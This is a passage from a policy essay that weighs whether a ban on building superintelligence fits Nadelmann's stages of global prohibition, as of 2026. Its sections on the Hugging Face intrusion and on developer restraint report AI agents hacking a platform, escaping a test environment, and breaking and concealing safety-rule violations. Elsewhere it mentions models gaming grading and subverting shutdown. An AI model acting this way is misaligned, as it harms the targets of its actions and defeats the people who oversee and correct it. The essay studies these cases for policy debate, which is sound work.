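But Nadelmann wrote about norms that bind both states and private persons, and some of the offenders in his cases were large enterprises with official backing, such as the Royal African Company. A state can also fine a company, close it or prosecute its directors. Enforcement may even be easier, because a handful of firms with large data centres are easier to find than thousands of coca growers.

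The comparison fails if a powerful government builds superintelligence itself or treats a company's work as a national project, because that government is unlikely to prosecute the people doing the work. Other governments would have to rely on inspections, sanctions or threats, as they do in arms control.

### Harm that has not happened yet

Campaigners against piracy and the slave trade could point to people who had been robbed, enslaved or killed. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so campaigners against it have to ask governments to act on predictions of harm, and specialists disagree about how dangerous it would be.

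Governments have banned a weapon before its wide deployment at least once, when they prohibited blinding laser weapons in 1995. *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996) describes this as the first such ban on a specific weapon in more than 100 years. The weapon was not entirely hypothetical, since Britain had put a laser device on warships in the early 1980s and Inter Press Service mentioned unsubstantiated reports of laser weapons in the Iran-Iraq war and the former Yugoslavia. But no army had blinded large numbers of soldiers with lasers.

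Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. It tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recalls little discussion because most governments did not know about the research and thought such weapons were science fiction. A few governments interested in the weapons opposed the proposal.

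The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), where Doswald-Beck was a lawyer, then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to gather evidence on how lasers damage the eye and how sudden blindness affects soldiers. Opponents argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. In 1994 the ICRC published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, which gave the public a past injury to compare with the predicted one.

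By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a ban on blinding lasers, and only the American delegation opposed it outright. At an arms fair that spring, the Chinese company Norinco marketed a portable laser with a leaflet that listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among its main uses. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck says these developments ended much of the indifference among government ministries that had thought such weapons were far off.

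In May, Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes, which prompted a review in the Defense Department. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in support of a ban. The department reversed its position on 1 September, three weeks before governments met in Vienna to review the CCW, and cancelled the rifle-mounted laser in October. The Vienna conference adopted the ban as a new protocol to the CCW on 13 October 1995. The protocol took effect in July 1998, and lagen.nu's *CCW Protocol (IV) on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) lists 130 parties.

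The ban on blinding lasers largely skipped stages one and four. Most societies had never accepted the weapons as legitimate, because they had never considered them. The protocol neither requires parties to pass criminal laws against private makers or sellers nor provides for police cooperation. Britain and the United States worried that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone while using ordinary lasers might face war crimes charges, so the negotiators put the duty to take precautions on states. The order of events also differs from Nadelmann's, since Sweden was promoting a ban abroad long before the United States disowned the weapon. The result resembles stage five in that the weapons are rare, but there was never a large trade to suppress.

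Something can be prohibited before it has any victims, and people can quickly stop seeing it as science fiction. Superintelligence is harder to prohibit than blinding lasers were. Those lasers were a minor part of military technology, and the protocol banning them let armies keep the lasers they valued for measuring distances and aiming weapons. Superintelligence is potentially far more valuable to whoever builds it, so governments would be giving up much more.

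The other difficulty is timing. Governments paid attention to blinding lasers once companies had working models to sell, and they could safely wait because one laser could injure only a limited number of people. Many opponents of superintelligence fear that the first working system could escape human control. If they are right, governments that waited for a working system would act too late. The protocol on blinding lasers bans only their use and transfer. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. Campaigners against superintelligence mainly want to stop its production.

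### Choosing the activity

The stage also depends on how the activity is defined. Friedrichs, in *International drug prohibition*, observes that vague disapproval is not enough to justify repression. A formal regime has to specify which substances it forbids, and whether it forbids trafficking, consumption or both. With AI, the activity could be all frontier development, the development of superintelligence, or a single harmful use.

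Frontier AI development as a whole is the easiest to place. It belongs at stage one because it is legal in all the major economies and governments encourage it. Some narrow uses of AI are much further along. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary pictures of people into realistic nude or sexual images without their consent.

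Unlike the campaign against superintelligence, the campaign for this ban could point to existing victims and, in part, build on an existing prohibition. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) says the ban followed global outrage that year over nude images that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had produced of people without their consent. Michael McNamara, one of the lawmakers responsible for the bill, said in the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* that the apps "impact real people", overwhelmingly women. Child sexual abuse material was already illegal, so part of the ban extended that prohibition.

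The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) forbids companies to market such a system if it is intended to make these images. It also covers general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with them and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Users break the law if they deliberately generate the images. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

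This is a real prohibition, but it falls short of a global regime because it covers one region and relies mainly on fines. Under the regulation's preamble, companies may still develop the technical ability to generate and alter images. Like the protocol on blinding lasers, the ban restricts what people do with a technology but leaves them free to build it. A law modelled on it could forbid companies to sell superintelligence while allowing them to create it in their own laboratories.

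From here on, "the activity" means developing superintelligence, because that is what campaigners are asking governments to forbid. It is harder to define than either alternative because the same companies do frontier AI research with the same computers, nobody knows exactly which model would count as superintelligence, and current bills define the term in different ways.

The negotiators in Vienna faced a smaller version of this problem, because some lasers could damage both optical equipment and eyes. They had agreed to ban lasers "specifically designed" to blind, but the French delegation took this to mean lasers with no other purpose, while the Americans meant any laser for which blinding was one purpose. The final text explicitly adopted the American meaning. A ban on developing superintelligence would also have to specify whether it covers companies that build general-purpose models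 and have superintelligence as one of their aims. Until governments decide this, a rule on frontier AI counts as movement towards prohibition only if it would stop someone from building superintelligence.

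## Is building superintelligence still accepted, or has it been redefined as an evil?

Critics usually condemn an activity long before governments give it up. Quakers in Pennsylvania protested against slavery in 1688, but Parliament did not ban the British slave trade until 1807. Nadelmann's stage two covers both changes. This section looks at them separately because, by December 2026, criticism of superintelligence had gone much further than any retreat by governments.

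### The October 2025 statement

The best-known condemnation is a one-sentence statement released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the release that day. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

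Researchers could in principle meet the safety condition by solving a technical problem. The buy-in condition requires public consent, and without it the work would stay blocked even if every scientist agreed that it was safe. FLI did not say who would declare a consensus or how public support would be measured. Its definition of superintelligence is also loose. FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while Bloomberg described it as vastly more capable than humans. A system that only narrowly outperformed all humans at most cognitive tasks would meet FLI's definition but not Bloomberg's.

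The signatories are an unusually mixed group. AI Safety Newsletter counted five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time among them. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern AI, but also Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed, as did two American evangelical leaders and Paolo Benanti, who has advised the Vatican on AI. Scientists from the field itself have led the work of redefinition, whereas Nadelmann expected legal scholars and religious groups to lead it.

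The signatories disagree about whether the statement they signed calls for a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that might cause human extinction. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause that campaigners had sought in 2023.

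### What the critics object to

Most of the scientific criticism is about danger. Bengio's comment on the statement described what researchers would have to work out in order "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests that he would accept the goal if they succeeded. In November 2026 Hinton told an audience in Toronto that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. At the same event, Forbes Australia reported, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. He worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. These predictions about what the systems will do imply that developers are reckless, but not that the aim itself is wrong.

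*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that anyone who builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques will cause human extinction. On the book's companion website, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* calls the technology "global suicide" and defends a treaty that members would enforce by military action if necessary.

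The website argues from self-interest that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to race, since its own leaders and their children would die too. North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has not used them, because its leaders don't want to be destroyed. On this account, people who expect some country to cheat are imagining leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. The website accepts that a reckless state might take that bet, but disputes those odds.

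If governments accepted this, they would need far less moral persuasion than they did over the slave trade, which made its investors rich and did them no physical harm. But most specialists think the odds are closer to a reckless bet than to certain death. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, once AI could outperform humans at every task. Bengio's estimate that year was 20 per cent. The paper therefore argues from the more modest premise that even a 10 per cent risk of extinction is unacceptable, since nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times smaller.

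Openly moral language comes mainly from religious and public figures. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical signatories, called creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Mark Beall, who also signed, called superintelligence without proper safeguards possibly the ultimate expression of human hubris. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, said that pursuing it threatens the foundations of our common humanity. The actor Stephen Fry and the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that nobody needs it, because narrower and controllable tools can deliver the benefits. The slave trade was easier to suppress because employers could turn to other cheap labour, and campaigners against superintelligence are offering an equivalent substitute.

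Religious criticism of AI can stop short of condemnation. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October 2026, according to Catholic World News, he told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. He added that many of the necessary ethical principles were already known, but that the world lacked institutions to apply them. A government could follow that advice and still allow companies to build superintelligence.

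### Critics inside the companies

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories, who later numbered 1,171, include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

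The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but left open whether anyone should use them. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated this request as a call to slow down. Some signatories did go further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that no company or country would stop on its own, and said that survival required coordination to slow it.

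People who profit from an activity have criticised it before. Benjamin Franklin commissioned three privateers although he wanted to abolish privateering. But industry leaders in Nadelmann's cases rarely described their own work as a danger to everyone. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. These admissions make it much harder to dismiss critics as ignorant outsiders. They also weaken the moral charge against the work, because a person can evidently acknowledge the danger, continue the work and remain respectable.

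### Public opinion

FLI published its statement along with a national poll of about 2,000 American adults, which it conducted in late September and early October 2025. Hardin reports that 64 per cent thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the existing unregulated development.

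The wording makes some of these figures less clear than they look. The 5 per cent had endorsed "fast, unregulated development", according to a summary of the findings quoted in a reader's comment on *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 forum post by plex. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", which is too strong because that group includes people who would be content for companies to carry on under stricter rules. The 64 per cent figure is better evidence for the campaign, but it combines respondents who want proof of safety first with those who never want superintelligence, and only the second group clearly regard it as something to forbid for good.

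A campaign group commissioned the poll, and few respondents could have had settled views about a technology that did not exist. Still, the result suggests that most Americans would not find a demand for prohibition extreme. It can't show how opinion moved in 2026, because respondents answered before the event that most changed the debate that year.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, between May and July 2026 during a test that OpenAI had initiated. An AI agent is software that carries out tasks on its own instead of only answering questions.

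The incident gave campaigners a case with a named victim. Until then, they had relied mostly on forecasts and laboratory experiments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, made the incident the subject of its first brief. In the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

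The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI's test had neglected basic cybersecurity. Its more serious lesson was that the way developers train agents can leave them with goals that nobody gave them, and that agents may break safety rules they know about and then conceal it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that these systems would stay controllable. It also said that stopping this incident gave no assurance about more capable systems.

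In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to this reading. They argue that the panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and gave too little attention to liability, a remedy societies have long used against careless companies.

The disagreement affects how far the incident supports a prohibition. If OpenAI was careless, courts and regulators can punish it and let other companies continue. If the training methods are at fault, every developer that uses them runs a similar risk, and the case for stopping all of them is stronger. The panel's account is consistent with both explanations, since better security would have contained these agents whatever goals they had.

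The incident quickly moved the subject up the diplomatic agenda. In the week of the panel's brief, Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly that the world needed "responsible pacing" of AI. The UN Security Council then heard from Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. In *Statement*, FLI's response to the meetings, Aguirre (2026) said that AI companies had "already lost control of their products" and that the products were escaping containment and committing crimes.

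That is the language of criminal law, but most of Aguirre's demands were for regulation, including licences, legal liability and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets. The main exception was a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors. The incident may have helped the case for controls more than the case for a ban. Its immediate victim was a company, whose losses were far less grave than the suffering that campaigners against the slave trade could describe.

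### Is "too dangerous for now" the same as "evil"?

Nadelmann wrote of activities being redefined as a problem and an evil. By the end of 2026, a large and respected group of critics regarded the race to superintelligence as a problem. It is less clear that their objection, which was conditional, amounts to calling it an evil.

The history of the slave trade suggests that opposing superintelligence only until engineers can control it is different from considering it evil. Abolitionists thought the trade was wrong however safely captains ran their ships, and Parliament's limits on crowding in 1788 left their main objection untouched. Russell's account of the statement is closer to the way governments treat new medicines. A drug company may not sell a product until trials show that it is safe, but nobody thinks developing it is evil.

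Supporters of drug prohibition, by contrast, have relied heavily on arguments about the harm drugs cause. The preamble of the 1961 convention calls addiction "a serious evil for the individual", but the convention also permits opiates for medical and scientific use. A global prohibition regime can therefore rest on danger and include an exception for safe use, so the condition in the FLI statement does not disqualify the prohibition it calls for.

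A more useful test is how people regard someone who goes ahead anyway. A trafficker who sells heroin outside the medical exception is a criminal, and most people think badly of him. If superintelligence is seen as dangerous for now, a developer who proceeds without a scientific consensus should meet some of the same disapproval. There are signs of this. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil told the General Assembly that a handful of technology companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The demand for public buy-in is also partly moral. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, complained in 2025 that nobody building these systems had asked humanity whether it agreed.

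But the stigma is weak. The Security Council invited the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to advise it two months after more than a thousand of the industry's employees warned of disaster. Scientists who fear extinction still take jobs at these companies, often because they hope to make the technology safer. The redefinition of superintelligence as a problem is well advanced. Some religious leaders, campaigners and politicians have also begun to treat it as an evil, but most of the people who worry about it have not.

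### What governments do themselves

In the historical cases, a state left stage one by ending its own participation and disowning the activity. No major AI power had done anything comparable by December 2026.

The American government moved in the opposite direction. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would accept no "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. Xinhua quoted him as saying that the United States would "encourage it, not rein it in". *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech* (Revell, 2026) reports that he promised the country would win. Trump compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change and dismissed both. According to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026), he misrepresented a 2018 UN climate report as a forecast that everyone would die.

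Kovac (2026), *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, reports that Trump said "we have to be careful" but refused to stifle the growth of AI, which he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. He declared this support publicly, at the UN. A government that had become embarrassed about developing AI would probably say less, or deny its role, as Russia did over cluster bombs in 2008.

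In the speech, Trump used "super intelligence" to mean all AI, because he dislikes the word "artificial", which he said makes the technology sound fake. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) reported that he later signed an executive order to adopt the name across federal agencies. An official American document that promotes "super intelligence" may therefore be about ordinary chatbots. The speech is strong evidence that Washington backs frontier AI and rejects international control, but weaker evidence of a deliberate policy to build systems that surpass every human. Still, a government that will not restrain frontier AI is unlikely to restrain that work either.

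A week after the speech, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord shows that the administration accepts some need for safeguards but treats the companies as partners in a national project.

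China's government also promotes AI, while calling for international safety rules. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in August 2025 its "AI Plus" directive ordered officials to spread the technology through industry, science and public services. These plans concern AI in general and focus more on applying it than on surpassing human ability. But Chinese companies openly pursue superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named it as the ultimate goal in September 2025.

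European leaders criticise the AI race but also want to join it. French President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that every region should have its own computing power and large language models, and that France intended to join the race to build frontier models. He also called for public capacity to audit such systems, so that governments would not depend on a few private companies. In November 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced plans for seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, costing about €30 billion. The centres could serve many purposes, but the investment shows that the European Union regards advanced AI as something to sponsor.

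Other leaders were more cautious. President Alexander Stubb of Finland said the choice was to "compete, cooperate or slow down" and preferred cooperation. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted a single set of global standards that would realize AI's potential while limiting its risks. Neither proposed to give up AI development. President Lula of Brazil used the sharpest language, but Brazil has no leading frontier developer, so it loses little from his condemnation. The American government similarly lost little when it closed the opium shops of Manila.

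Companies also behave as though their goal were respectable. In 2025 Meta put its most advanced AI work into a division called Superintelligence Labs. Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 and Alphabet up to $205 billion, Fortune reported that October. Much of this money buys data centres that also run ordinary products, so not all of it counts as spending on superintelligence. But investors and governments have seen companies advertise the goal and have mostly responded with money and permits.

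Governments therefore still treat superintelligence development much as Britain treated the slave trade in the 1780s, when the trade had respectable opponents in public life but full official protection. This puts their involvement at stage one. The comparison is not a judgment about the morality of either activity.

### The case for continuing

Supporters also defend building superintelligence on grounds other than national rivalry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives one of the fullest defences from someone who takes the dangers seriously. Amodei trained as a biologist, hoping to find treatments for diseases that had affected his family, and moved into AI because he came to think it would be the most effective way to speed up that research. He expects AI to bring very large benefits in medicine, science and poverty reduction. If he is right, a long prohibition would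 also lead to deaths from diseases that AI could have helped to cure.

Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can inspect them, and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. In his view, a careful company can also influence the rest of the industry because rivals copy its practices to attract staff and customers, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He thinks well-made AI would also be among the best defences against systems that others build carelessly or use for harm.

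He concludes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too great to forgo, and that developers can make it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. OpenAI adds that competition drives progress and prevents a concentration of power. OpenAI's leaders say in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI already speeds up scientific discovery and strengthens national security, and that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

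The argument about rivals is the hardest for campaigners to answer, because many of them accept its main premise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause. It also grants that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies and that the political will for this ban does not exist. It responds by proposing that the United States and China stop together and bring everyone else in.

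*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) disputes Amodei's confidence about safety. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. That is much longer than America's lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and would resume it, slowly, only if negotiations failed.

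These positions differ on how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence, which nobody can currently demonstrate, and on whether China would agree to stop, which the American government has not tested by making the offer. Fear of a stronger maritime rival similarly led the American government to retain privateering in 1797. Such fear can keep an activity going long after people stop admiring it. But Amodei also defends AI as a good in itself, which American officials seldom did with privateering, so AI's legitimacy doesn't depend entirely on the race with China.

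### Restraint by the developers

On 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each published proposals for restraint. Anthropic had already decided on its own to postpone pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it wanted a higher standard of alignment and of security around the model than it had yet reached, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

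Anthropic thereby concedes that its safeguards were not good enough for its next model, and that a company should accept a commercial cost to improve them. Amodei also wants legislation to limit the speed of development. He does not concede that the company should abandon its goal or that outsiders should decide when it may resume. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction but said it did not go far enough. The AI Futures Project estimated from its modelling that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

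OpenAI's offer goes further in principle, though its practical terms are vaguer. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would give up superintelligence if building it meant losing human control of the future. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models could pass each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

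One of OpenAI's admissions is close to the campaigners' argument. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman, who wrote that even "perfectly aligned AI" might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If so, good engineering alone can't make every degree of superintelligence acceptable, and society has to decide how far to go. OpenAI also said that after an agent escaped a closed test environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at "a real competitive cost".

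Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies observed it, or what would happen to companies that didn't. Their limits also govern how far superintelligence may surpass people, which assumes that companies may build some form of it. Parliament's 1788 limits on slave ships similarly allowed the slave trade to continue, and British merchants carried it on for another nineteen years.

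## Who is asking states to make it a crime?

In September 2026, lawmakers in Washington and London introduced bills that would send people to prison for building superintelligence. The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed that November would instead be an agreement among AI laboratories. Nadelmann's third stage begins when the proponents of a prohibition press all states to criminalise an activity and conclude conventions against it. In the campaigns against the slave trade and opium, the clearest sign of this stage was a government taking up the cause abroad.

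### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Their announcement cited the Hugging Face intrusion, which involved more than a thousand OpenAI agents, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

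The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill defines this as a system that either exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system with modest general knowledge would therefore be illegal if it were good enough at hacking or weapons design to overpower people. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, gives overthrowing or undermining the American government as an example of disempowerment.

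A permanent ban is stricter than the prohibition in the October 2025 statement, which would end once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public accepted it. Congress could repeal the law, but a company could not earn an exemption by solving the safety problem.

The bill would also pause work on less capable systems. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that amount, so the pause would stop every leading company's work on its next large model. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

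After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before releasing a system publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This part of the bill is regulation, since it permits the work under conditions. The department would also enforce the ban by monitoring frontier systems and supervising the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

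Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. A company could not treat its own dissolution as a cost of business, as some British slave traders did with the first penalties against them.

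The bill's clause closest to stage three would make it American policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls to prevent the development of superintelligence anywhere in the world. The new department would work on these agreements with the State Department. Sanders compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. Those talks produced an arms control treaty that bound two governments, but a worldwide ban would also need national laws against private developers.

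Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and objected to taking that gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. But even some groups that worry about superintelligence withheld support. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

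The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Republicans control Congress, President Trump opposes controls on AI, and Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. By November, Casar was promoting a "skinny bill" for the next Congress. It would target only recursive self-improvement and might attract some Republicans. If the present Congress does not pass the full ban before it ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

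### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule. This rule lets an MP outside the government speak briefly in favour of a new law. An opponent may reply, and the House then decides whether the MP may bring in the bill. The procedure is a good way to win attention, but according to Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks legislation, such a bill is unlikely to progress unless it is high on the list for its second reading (the first full debate) or no MP is expected to object to it.

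Sobel told MPs that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. He welcomed AI's benefits for science and medicine, but said superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the nonprofit ControlAI drew up the bill and says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. Trying to spread a prohibition across borders is typical of what Andreas and Nadelmann called transnational moral entrepreneurs.

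ControlAI's full draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by its threat to the state, which is very different from the American definition. A system qualifies if it can seriously damage British security because it is able to defeat, displace or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft does not compare the system's intelligence with a human's.

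Under the draft, a person would commit a crime by intentionally trying to develop superintelligence or by recklessly disregarding the risk of developing it. Neither good intentions nor a company's voluntary safety commitments would be a defence to a charge of intentional development. Deploying or operating such a system would be a separate offence. Individuals could receive a life sentence. Companies could be liable for £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and courts would order the destruction of the models, data and equipment involved.

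The draft also binds the Crown, meaning the British government, so the government could not build superintelligence in its own laboratories. Under another clause, the law would cover a manager in California who directed work in London, but not work that a company carried out wholly in another country. A developer could therefore escape the ban by leaving Britain. Nadelmann thought this practical problem drove governments towards international conventions.

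ControlAI's draft bill would require the home secretary to seek a treaty for a worldwide ban. The treaty should provide for inspections, let other states join later and include measures to induce reluctant states to join. The home secretary would have to convene or help convene a ministerial meeting on the ban every six months and report to Parliament each year on progress towards a treaty. If Parliament passed these provisions, Britain would be legally required to promote prohibition abroad, which it did by choice with the slave trade after 1814.

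On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to pursue an international agreement. They also wanted Britain to build a "coalition of the willing" that could begin without waiting for every state.

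The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Ministers were, however, exploring narrower measures against threats to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Regulation can come before prohibition, as it did with the opium trade, but these measures would be a step towards a ban on superintelligence only if they stopped someone from building it.

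The bill was due for its second reading on Friday 13 November, but UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed it twelfth that day, and the Commons usually has time for only the first few private members' bills on a Friday. MPs almost certainly did not reach Sobel's, since *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate planned for the following Thursday as the first on that subject in the Commons chamber.

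Ben Lake, an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, secured that debate. He wanted the government to restrict the development of "runaway machine intelligence", introduce binding rules for the most powerful systems and use the G20 presidency to lead international cooperation. Backbench debates put pressure on ministers but do not make law. In January 2026, the House of Lords had already debated the risk of AI systems becoming more powerful than their creators, at the request of Lord Fairfax, according to Westminster Brief.

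### Demands for an international agreement

Other campaigners have appealed directly for an international agreement. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, and to enforce them strongly. Their examples of what to prohibit included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and allowing systems to copy themselves or resist being switched off.

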